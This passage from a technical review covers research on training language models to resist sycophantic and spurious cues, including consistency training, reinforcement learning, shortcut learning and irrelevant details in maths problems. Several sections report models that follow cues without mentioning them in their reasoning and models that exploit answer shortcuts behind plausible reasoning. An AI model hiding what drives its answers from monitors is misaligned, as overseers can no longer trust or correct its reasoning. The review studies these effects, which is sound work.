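where h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. The average covers only the text that the two prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model unstable. If the cue comes before the question, the shared text includes the whole question. If it comes last, almost nothing is left to train on.

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching activations could work. While Gemma 2 2B, a small model, processed a prompt with a cue, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The share of questions on which it avoided the suggested wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. Overwriting a single layer raised the share only to 65%, so they trained all the layers.

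The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off.

| Training | Avoided the suggested wrong answer | MMLU accuracy without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuning on old GPT-3.5-Turbo responses | 81.4% | 66.4% |

ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points. BCT did somewhat better on both measures. DPO, which trained the model to prefer the response it gave without the cue to the one it gave with it, made sycophancy much worse, although it had been the best method for Gemma 2 2B. Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy equally well. That fits the Gemma results, where both methods took Gemma 3 27B from 68% to about 80%, but not the Gemini results.

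A third method, attention consistency training (AttCT), matches a model's attention weights with and without the cue. Each attention head spreads a total weight of one over the words so far, and these weights determine which words influence the next step. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues penalise the difference between a head's two sets of weights over the words that both prompts contain. They measure it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. Averaged over five models, AttCT cut the biased reasoning rate on their held-out test to 1.9% of its original value. That test had new questions but used the wordings of the training cue, so it was much easier than Chua and colleagues' test, which used new kinds of cue.

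### A cue that still works but goes unmentioned

BCT trains a model on responses it wrote without seeing a cue, so they never mention one. Training therefore penalises any mention of the cue as well as any change of answer. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and then examined questions on which a cue still changed the answer. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often in these cases, for the trained cue and for new ones. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would miss more of the remaining errors. Part of the drop could be a selection effect, since BCT may mainly fix the cases in which a model openly defers to the cue.

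Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning and looks only at the final answer. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Let p be the share of responses with the cue that give the cued answer, and p₀ the share without it. A response to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 if not. Suppose the model gives the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that does not earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. The model shifts away from the cued answer until the two rates match. What it writes about the cue along the way has no direct effect on the reward.

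RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any new kind of cue in either model, though it reduced mentions of the trained cue in GPT-OSS-20B. Compared with BCT, it lowered cue following less on the trained cue, equally on new cues for Llama, and more on new cues for GPT-OSS-20B. RMCT learned from only 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 examples, but RMCT required sampling more than 16,000 responses to those questions.

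### Four methods on the same data

The four methods came with different data, models and tests. The tests used only cues that named a wrong answer, so they couldn't measure selectivity. Irpan and colleagues had warned that models might learn to ignore too much. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). Gupta had also co-written the papers that introduced AttCT and RMCT.

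Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained with all four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt began with a suggested answer, which was right for 239 of the questions. The models gave only a letter, without reasoning. The table shows harmful-cue following. This is the share of questions, among those a model answered correctly without a cue, where it switched to the wrong answer that a cue suggested.

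| Method | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, five new cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, five new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods worked on the trained cue, but the gains on new kinds of cue were much smaller. RMCT scored best throughout, though the Gemma scores overstate its benefit. After RMCT, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions when given no cue, and a model that favours D will seem to resist any cue toward another letter. Once Gupta and colleagues adjusted for this preference, RMCT did about as well as BCT on new cues for Gemma, but it remained clearly ahead on Llama.

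### Right suggestions lose as much influence as wrong ones

To test selectivity, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They then added a cue suggesting either the right answer or a different wrong one. Using the same questions for both cues rules out a difference in difficulty. The table shows how often the model chose the suggested answer before and after training, with the cue placed before the answer options.

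| Model and method | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Before training, a correct suggestion led the model to correct its answer on about six in ten of these questions. After BCT, Gemma accepted only 6% of correct suggestions. Acceptance of correct suggestions fell by between 2 percentage points less and 7 points more than acceptance of wrong ones, so the training reduced both almost equally.

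A second comparison used a wider set of questions and cue positions. It measured how much each method reduced how often the model followed correct suggestions on questions it got wrong by itself, and how often it followed wrong suggestions on questions it got right by itself. Gupta and colleagues would have called a method selective if the first reduction was at most half the second. The first reduction was instead 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as the second, except for BCT on Llama, where it was 3.6 times as large because BCT hardly reduced how often the model followed wrong suggestions.

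Gupta and colleagues wrote down 27 predictions before the relevant experiments, and only 14 came true. One correct prediction was that every method would make right suggestions less effective in every training run. They planned the detailed comparisons of right and wrong cues only later, but the pattern is consistent enough that this is a minor concern.

### Why the objective predicts this

The training objectives explain the result. Let p₀(a | q) be the original model's probability of answer a to question q without a cue, and let h be the option that the cue names. BCT draws its target answers from p₀, so on average it minimises

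−Σₐ p₀(a | q) log p(a | q, h).

This sum is smallest when p(a | q, h) = p₀(a | q) for every h, that is, when the cue makes no difference. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, and neither do the objectives of the other methods. The ACT and AttCT losses are zero when the cue leaves the activations or attention weights unchanged, and RMCT stops adjusting how often the model gives the cued answer once that answer is as common with the cue as without it.

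Suppose that, without a cue, a model gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.7 and the right answer C with probability 0.3. A user suggests C, and the model's probability of C rises to 0.8. The average loss is

−0.7 log 0.2 − 0.3 log 0.8 ≈ 1.19.

If the model ignored the user and went back to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss would be 0.61. Training therefore rewards the model for giving up a right answer it had accepted from the user.

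Gemma's saved answer disagreed with the suggestion on 144 of the 239 questions where the suggestion was correct, and Llama's disagreed on 114. On those questions, BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion. When the saved answer agreed with the suggestion, the example still could not teach the model to trust the user, because ignoring the suggestion would have produced the same answer.

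### Cues after the answer options

In the training data, the cue always came before the question. Gupta and colleagues then tested the model with the cue in three other places. The table shows how much each method reduced the model's tendency to follow harmful cues, as a share of its level before training. A negative figure means that the model followed wrong cues more after training.

| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of prompt |
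|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

The protection is weakest where the cue was originally strongest. A wrong suggestion at the end of the prompt originally misled Gemma on 88% of the questions it could answer, compared with 49% at the front. But strength alone does not explain the pattern, since among cues that were originally about equally effective, ACT on Llama removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. New wordings made little difference. For Gemma with RMCT, the preference for D again inflates the last two figures, which fall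 to 18% and 10% under a stricter count.

For ACT and AttCT, a likely reason is that the training taught the models to read the question and options as if the cue weren't there. When the cue comes last, the model has already read the question and options, and the cue can affect the answer in another way. Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

The original BCT recipe varied the cue's position, and restoring that variation helped. With training cues in all four positions, BCT made Gemma 93% less likely to follow a harmful cue at the end of the prompt, and Llama 55% less likely. On Llama, however, the reduction for cues at the front fell from 72% to 38%. Both models also followed correct suggestions less often, and this drop was larger than under ordinary BCT.

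### The heads that carry the cue

Earlier work by the same group found a few attention heads through which a suggestion in the prompt influences the model's answer. Some attend from the answer position to the suggested letter, and others pass its effect on. The heads already do this after pre-training, before any assistant training. If consistency training had removed this pathway, the remaining errors would have to come from another mechanism.

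Gupta and colleagues tested this by patching. On questions where a cue still misled the trained model, they replaced the output of these heads (seven in Gemma, three in Llama) with their output on the same question without the cue. This corrected 84% to 91% of the errors in Gemma and 60% to 81% in Llama, compared with 82% in the untrained Gemma and 65% in the untrained Llama. Patching random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12%. Most of the trained models' errors came from the new kinds of cue, because few errors on the trained cue remained.

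Instead, the training seems to reduce what reaches these heads. Gupta and colleagues copied the attention weights of a few layers from an ACT or AttCT model into the original. Copying layers before the heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying layers after them reproduced at most 8%. In Gemma, the heads that read the cue also gave it about a fifth less attention on questions that ACT or AttCT had fixed, but nearly as much as before on questions where the cue still worked.

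If the route from cue to answer remains in place, further training could reactivate it. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on harmless instructions, the rate of following the trained cue rose from 12% to 19% for Gemma with BCT and from 4% to 19% for Llama with RMCT. The rate also rose in models without consistency training, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the effect of consistency training is fragile.

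### When a suggestion is evidence

A model should ignore a suggested answer if the suggestion carries no information about which answer is correct. Suppose a question has four options and users who suggest an answer are right with probability r. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the other options and are unrelated to the model's own, the model should multiply its probability for the suggested option by r, multiply the others by (1 − r)/3, and rescale them all so that they sum to 1. This is the same multiplication as in product-of-experts training, with the user as the second expert.

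A suggestion chosen at random is right 25% of the time. All four multipliers are then 0.25 and nothing changes, so BCT teaches the correct response to its own training cues. Real users are usually right more often than chance. If a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.3, and a user suggests B, the model should switch to B if such users are right more than 36% of the time. If it gives A 0.97 and B 0.01, it should switch only if they are right more than 97% of the time. The same suggestion can therefore justify a much larger change on a question that is hard for the model than on an easy one.

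The value of a suggestion also depends on who makes it. A programmer who has just run the code or a doctor who has examined the patient may know something that the prompt leaves out, while a student guessing at a quiz question probably doesn't. Sometimes even a well-informed suggestion should not affect the answer. If a doctor asks for an independent second opinion and the model favors the diagnosis the doctor proposed because the doctor proposed it, the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation and count the same evidence twice. A model could avoid this by giving its own view first and then explaining how the suggestion changes it, but BCT discourages mentioning the suggestion.

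Gupta and colleagues tried to build this kind of judgement into BCT. One variant, Bayes-BCT, drew its target answers from the formula above with r set to 0.8. Another, gold-gated BCT, used the correct answers to choose its targets. It kept the model's answer if that was right, used the suggestion if only the suggestion was right, and dropped the example if both were wrong. The table gives the results for Gemma, averaged over the four cue positions.

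| Training | Fall in following wrong suggestions | Fall in following right suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 30 points | 38 points |
| Bayes-BCT | 19 points | 28 points |
| Gold-gated BCT | 23 points | 24 points |
| Control without cues | 16 points | 17 points |

Both variants preserved more of the right suggestions' influence, but only by weakening the training's overall effect. On Llama, neither clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong suggestions. Bayes-BCT's failure is not surprising. Its formula sets the probability that the user is right at 80%, but only 20% of the suggestions in the data were right, so many of its targets endorsed wrong suggestions. Gold-gated BCT's failure is more informative because all its targets were correct. A bare "I believe the answer is B" gives a model no basis for judging the speaker, so the model can be selective only if it recognises the right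 answer when someone suggests it. A small model may not be able to do that on questions it has just got wrong.

The comparison did not include larger models that reason before answering, which might do better. But Gupta and colleagues cite a result in which two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, trained toward a target equivalent to BCT's, also became less likely to agree with users who suggested the right answer. A more promising approach is to reward correct answers instead of unchanged ones, as in reinforcement learning on cues that are right half the time.

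## Claimed majorities and reinforcement learning

Consistency training rewards a model for keeping its answer unchanged, so it suppresses right suggestions along with wrong ones. Epistemic Independence Training (EIT) rewards right answers instead. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, designed it for models that judge text. The cue is a fictitious claim about what most people believe, such as "90% of people believe option B is better", and half of these claims favor the right answer.

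Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, was trained on 4,637 questions about maths, physics, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Each claim about a majority came after the answer options, in one of 24 wordings. The model wrote eight responses to every prompt, and training made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

### What each answer earns

The reward is the sum of these terms:

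- 0.1 for reasoning in the required format
- 1 for the right answer
- if the claim is wrong, another 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the claimed one
- if the claim is right, −0.3 for a wrong answer and nothing extra for the right one

With two options and the correct format, the possible totals are:

| Answer | Claim is wrong | Claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.1 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.6 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
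| Wrong | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 |

With more options, a wrong answer that the claim did not name would earn 0.1 when the claim is wrong.

A model that can answer every question correctly earns an average reward of 1.35 without using the claims, but an unsure model can benefit from them. On average, it earns 0.35 if it always follows the claim, 0.525 if it guesses without regard to the claim, and 0.70 if it always contradicts the claim. If it assigns probability p to the claimed option being right, agreeing earns 1.1p − 0.4(1 − p) on average and disagreeing earns 1.6(1 − p) − 0.2p. Agreeing earns more only if p is above 0.61. Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy must ignore the claim, but their reward slightly favours contradicting it.

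The reward terms that depend on the claim seem to matter. After the full training, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer with and without a wrong claim on 80.0% of test questions, up from 63.6%. Without those terms, the figure was only 65.8%. Rewarding accuracy alone made no visible difference, so making the claim right half the time was not enough by itself, even though such a claim gives no information about that reward.

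The balance of right and wrong claims in training also mattered. Training only on wrong claims raised the 63.6% figure to 84.2%, but the share of answers that stayed the same under a right claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, apparently because the model had learned to reject claims in general.

### Why the claims are right half the time

Like a user's suggestion, a claim carries no information if it is right only as often as a randomly chosen option. With k options, a claim should therefore be right one time in k, which is half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. If half the claims were right with four options, each of the other options would have about a 17% chance of being right, and a model could double its score from guessing by following the claim.

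Wang and colleagues reduced each MMLU-Pro question to one right and one wrong option, so the correct share is half. It would be 10% with ten options, which many of the original questions have. They also tested the trained model on the ten-option format, where training raised the proportion of answers that stayed the same under a wrong majority claim from 84.4% to 87.2%. This gain was smaller than with two options because the claims had misled the untrained model less often.

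### Results for Qwen3-4B

The test used 432 questions on biology, computer science, economics and health. It included cues that were absent from training: claims of authority ("Field experts recommend option B"), irrelevant distractions, and answer order, where the cue is that an option comes first. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Cue | Cue favours the right answer | Cue favours the wrong answer | Gap |
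|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% → 84.4% | 77.0% → 84.4% | – |
| Majority (trained) | 83.8% → 91.9% | 70.1% → 83.3% | 13.7 → 8.6 points |
| Authority | 82.5% → 87.9% | 73.1% → 75.6% | 9.4 → 12.3 points |
| Distraction | 78.8% → 77.5% | 45.9% → 85.0% | 32.9 → −7.5 points |
| Answer order | 93.2% → 90.4% | 47.7% → 40.9% | 45.5 → 49.5 points |

The main result is that accuracy under wrong majority claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3% after reinforcement learning. More than half of this 13.2-point gain could come from better task performance, since accuracy without any claim rose by 7.4 points. Wrong claims lowered accuracy by 6.9 points before training and 1.1 points after, while right claims raised it by 6.8 points before and 7.5 points after. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the harm from wrong claims while preserving the benefit of right ones, which consistency training failed to do.

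The evidence for it is thin, however. Even with all 432 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points. On 246 held-out questions from the training subjects, the gap between right and wrong majority claims grew from 8.0 to 9.6 points. Results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B give better support, where the gap fell from 13.1 to 6.8 points on the test subjects and from 7.7 to 3.9 on the training subjects.

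For Qwen3-4B, the table shows no transfer to authority claims, because the gap widened. Wang and colleagues report transfer because the share of answers that stayed the same under a wrong authority claim rose from 68.5% to 72.9%, but that share also rises when a model just becomes less erratic. Before training, 36.4% of Qwen3-4B's answers changed when a wrong majority claim appeared, but accuracy fell by only 6.9 points. If every answer was readable, about 22% of answers went from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right. The wrong claim can hardly have caused the changes from wrong to right. After training, the figures were about 11% and 9%, so both kinds of change became less common. Transfer was much clearer in Qwen3-1.7B, where the gap for authority claims fell from 14.8 to 3.7 points.

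Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model still accepted an authority's endorsement when it was correct. Correct endorsements raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 84.7% before training and from 76.7% to 89.3% after. But this test contained no incorrect endorsements, so a model that had become more deferential would have done just as well.

The gain from 45.9% to 85.0% on prompts with distractions is probably an artefact. The distractions are sentences such as "The person enjoys Italian cuisine and cooking pasta", which don't name an option, so it is unclear how they could favour the wrong answer or push a model below the 50% expected from guessing. The untrained model's four distraction scores on the test subjects also match those on the training subjects to within 0.1 points, which suggests a copying error. On two other benchmarks, the untrained model already scored above 80% with distractions,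 and training added 1.5 and 4.0 points.

Training did not reduce the model's preference for the first answer option. Most of the figures are multiples of 1/44, so this test may have used only 44 questions, and the small changes mean little. Consistency training also failed on answer order. The abstract of the paper's ICML 2026 version, *Treat Bias as Noise*, lists authority, distraction and verbosity as unseen cues but doesn't mention order.

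Wrong claims also kept much of their effect on other tests and models. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, a wrong authority claim reduced the trained model's accuracy from 85.0% to 43.0%. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy under wrong majority claims improved from 25.4% to 38.7%, still below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

### Other methods and larger models

The next table compares accuracy on the same test subjects. The warning prompt was an instruction to evaluate information independently of any reported consensus. Fine-tuning used examples of correct reasoning in response to prompts with majority claims. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that predict the answer equally well in different datasets.

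| Model and method | No claim | Wrong majority claim | Wrong authority claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 77.0% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Warning prompt | 75.4% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| Group DRO | 81.9% | 78.6% | 75.9% |
| IRM | 82.3% | 80.3% | 78.3% |
| EIT | 84.4% | 83.3% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 79.6% | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, EIT | 82.6% | 77.4% | 75.6% |

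EIT did best on majority claims, but it led fine-tuning and IRM by only about three points. IRM did better on authority claims, and the fine-tuned model scored 75.0% regardless of the right answer's position. The comparison with Group DRO is not quite fair, because Group DRO's groups were prompts with a claim and prompts without one, so it could not give extra weight to the prompts where the claim was wrong.

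The trained Qwen3-4B also beat the untrained Qwen3-14B, which scored 75.2% under wrong majority claims. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted training works better than using a larger model. But the trained Qwen3-4B was nearly five points ahead of the untrained Qwen3-8B even when the prompt contained no majority claim, so practice on this kind of question explains some of the difference. For Qwen3-8B, EIT reduced the loss from wrong majority claims only from 7.1 points to 5.2.

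Fine-tuning and EIT produced different reasoning. In a sample of 50 responses per method, 89% of the fine-tuned model's responses contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% checked the answer by calculation or logical steps, compared with 91% of EIT responses. Skipping these checks seems to have reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy under majority claims very little.

### Scores below chance

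With the warning prompt and no claim, Qwen3-4B scored 40.9% on the held-out questions from the training subjects, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Lack of knowledge surely does not explain a score below chance, and the model scored 75.4% on the test subjects with the same prompt.

The most likely explanation is that many responses contained no readable answer and were counted as errors. Training limited responses to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If the evaluation used the same limit, a model could easily have reached it before answering a maths or physics question, especially when instructed to evaluate everything carefully. If 90% of the readable answers were right, about 55% of the responses must have had no readable answer.

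Other scores also suggest a problem of this kind. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B changed its answer on almost 70% of test questions when told that a majority favored the right answer, while random guessing both times would change only half. Without the warning prompt, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 66.2% on questions from the training subjects, slightly below the smaller model's 68.2%.

EIT's reward encourages the model to finish in the required format. On those questions, accuracy without a claimed majority rose from 66.2% to 80.8%. Some of that gain, and some of the increase in steady answers, may come from the model finishing on time more often. Counting unreadable responses separately would show whether it does.

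### When reinforcement learning teaches the cue

Like standard training, reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives as much reward for following a predictive cue as for reasoning. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that such training favours the simpler shortcut whenever the data allow it, and that rewarding individual reasoning steps can rule the shortcut out.

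*When Confidence Rises Too Early* gives the simplest demonstration. The researchers numbered hard maths problems so that each problem's number was its answer, then trained Qwen2.5-3B on them by reinforcement learning until its reward exceeded that of a model trained without such numbers. The model trained with the numbers failed when the number was missing or misleading. Its written reasoning still looked plausible. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.62 when asked to spot the shortcut by reading the reasoning, while a method that tracked how early the model became certain of its answer reached 0.90.

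Cues can also get into the data by accident. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A test of it might ask where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that one rule answers 95% of the questions in the Hi-ToM dataset: give the object's location at the moment the first person named in the question leaves the scene. They found this rule by hand, then had a language model propose rules for eight datasets. They kept the rules that scored at least 20 points higher than both guessing and always giving the most common answer. This search and a check for word-level cues together flagged four of the eight datasets.

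They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on one of the flagged datasets, ExploreToM, and tested it on Hi-ToM.

| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |

All three kinds of training produced near-perfect scores on ExploreToM but made the model worse on Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM is a poor test of reasoning because its own shortcut works so well, but the drop shows that what the model learned did not carry over. On OpenToM, which has no detected shortcut, the model scored 89.1% after reinforcement learning with reasoning and 83.1% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with reasoning can evidently teach something useful when the data contain no easier way to earn the reward.

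A learned cue can also lead a model to make needless tool calls before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, for which running Python code helps. They added a cue to every factual question. After training, they added the same cue to maths problems, where searching is useless, and compared how often the model searched with and without it.

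| Cue in training | DeepMath, without → with cue | GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| A line reading "Source: WEB_INDEX_742" | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| An instruction to put the answer in tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

In models trained without a cue, adding one raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. Ordinary accuracy scores may not reveal that a cue triggers searches, because a model can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The web-index line raised the model's search rate on GSM8K problems by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

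Code-like cues on the maths problems did not produce a similar habit of running Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths barely changed. The cue's meaning also matters, since code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by no more than 3.5 points. The role of skill is still a guess, because the study used only two tools and one training run per condition.

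They also varied how reliably the answer-tag instruction went with factual questions, which tests the idea behind EIT from the other direction.

| Prompts with the cue that called for a search | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
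| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The habit nearly disappeared at 70%, so the cue did not have to be completely unpredictive. The threshold could well differ for another cue or a longer training run.

A developer can't adjust the balance in this way for cues that nobody has identified, so Yang and colleagues tried changing the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. A correct answer after one unnecessary search earned 0.5 instead of 1. This reduced the search rate on maths problems to at most 0.3%, with or without the cue, and accuracy on those problems stayed about the same or improved. But the results with this reward cover only maths, where a model that never searched would also look perfect, so they don't show whether the model still searched when a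 factual question required it.

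## Irrelevant facts and familiar names in reasoning problems

Solving a school mathematics problem usually requires every number in the text, so a model can learn the spurious cue that any number it reads belongs in the calculation. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) tests for this by adding details that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. It calls these details "NoOp" because they require no operation.

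In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. An altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. These kiwis still count toward the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

Researchers often report the loss of accuracy between the two versions as a relative gap:

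relative gap = |accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered problems| / accuracy on originals.

A model that scores 80% on the originals and 60% on the altered problems has a relative gap of 25%.

### Early results and a rebuilt test

The 2024 results are now out of date, but they made the test well known. The original problems are GSM8K questions with new names and numbers.

| Model | Original | With irrelevant detail | Relative gap |
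|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 16.5% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 33.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 77.7% |

Solved examples did not reliably help. Eight solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant detail, made almost no difference for some models, although a few weaker models improved a lot. Eight examples that each contained its own irrelevant detail didn't help Llama 3 8B and slightly lowered Phi-3's accuracy.

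Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But some of the added details are arguably relevant. One problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items and were marked wrong. A person might well do the same, since "if" suggests that the donation matters.

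Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their altered problems, so Qu and Gomes (2026) built a new set for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Claude Opus 4.7 generated three irrelevant details for each problem template, and a person chose one. Two control sets instead added neutral descriptions of similar length, one with the same number as the irrelevant detail and one with no number. The tested models reasoned step by step.

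| Addition to the problem | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, no number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral, same number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Irrelevant detail | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Most of the harm came from wording that made an irrelevant number seem relevant. The number itself did some harm, and extra length did almost none. The choice of details probably also matters a lot, since Gemma 2 9B had a relative gap of 72% on the 2024 problems and 35% on the new ones, though the prompts differed too.

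### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

The best recent models lose very little accuracy. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on logic problems with and without 20 irrelevant rules:

| Model | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 96.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% | 10.9% |
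| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% | 19.6% |

The two GPT-5.4 rows suggest that reasoning protects against irrelevant rules, although the model without reasoning also scored much lower on the plain problems. Qwen3-32B lost the most, 26.4 points. In a control for text length, it lost only about one point.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the 100 school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used to build their test. Adding distracting context made performance collapse in only one model, the older GPT-4o-mini.

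Results are worse in Bangla than in English. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant details reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most harmful details gave quantities for someone or something related to the subject of the question. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the language, because the models and problems differ from those in the English tests.

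### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that irrelevant sentences sharply lowered accuracy on school problems and that this instruction helped. Taking the most common answer from several attempts also helped.

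*Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (2024), however, found that models often failed to follow a plain instruction to ignore irrelevant facts. The proposed explanation is that the instruction does not specify which facts are irrelevant. The paper's method, I³C, first has the model identify the irrelevant conditions and then instructs it to ignore them.

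An instruction like this could also lead a model to discard facts it needs. Suppose Oliver instead gives five of Sunday's kiwis to his sister, so the right answer is 185. A model that always subtracts the five gets this version right but the "smaller than average" version wrong. Accuracy on NoOp problems alone would reveal that error, but it can't distinguish a model that solves both versions from one that ignores every added detail and so answers 190 here.

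There seems to be little published evidence on how often these prompts make models discard relevant facts. Such evidence would be easy to collect, because Mirzadeh and colleagues also made GSM-P1, a set in which each problem has one extra clause that changes the calculation. Testing the same prompt on both sets would measure how well models ignore irrelevant facts while still using relevant ones.

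Developers can also train models on problems with irrelevant details. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training with strong distractors improved accuracy in and out of distribution.

### Where the detail enters the solution

Qu and Gomes also looked for where in Llama 3.3 70B the irrelevant detail causes errors. They took problems that the model solved with a neutral addition but not with an irrelevant detail, and copied its internal activity on the neutral version into its processing of the version with the irrelevant detail, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22 of 80, this fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, it had only a tenth of that effect. Other experiments suggested that between these layers the model selects which operations it will use, so the error apparently occurs when it selects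 subtraction, before it does any arithmetic.

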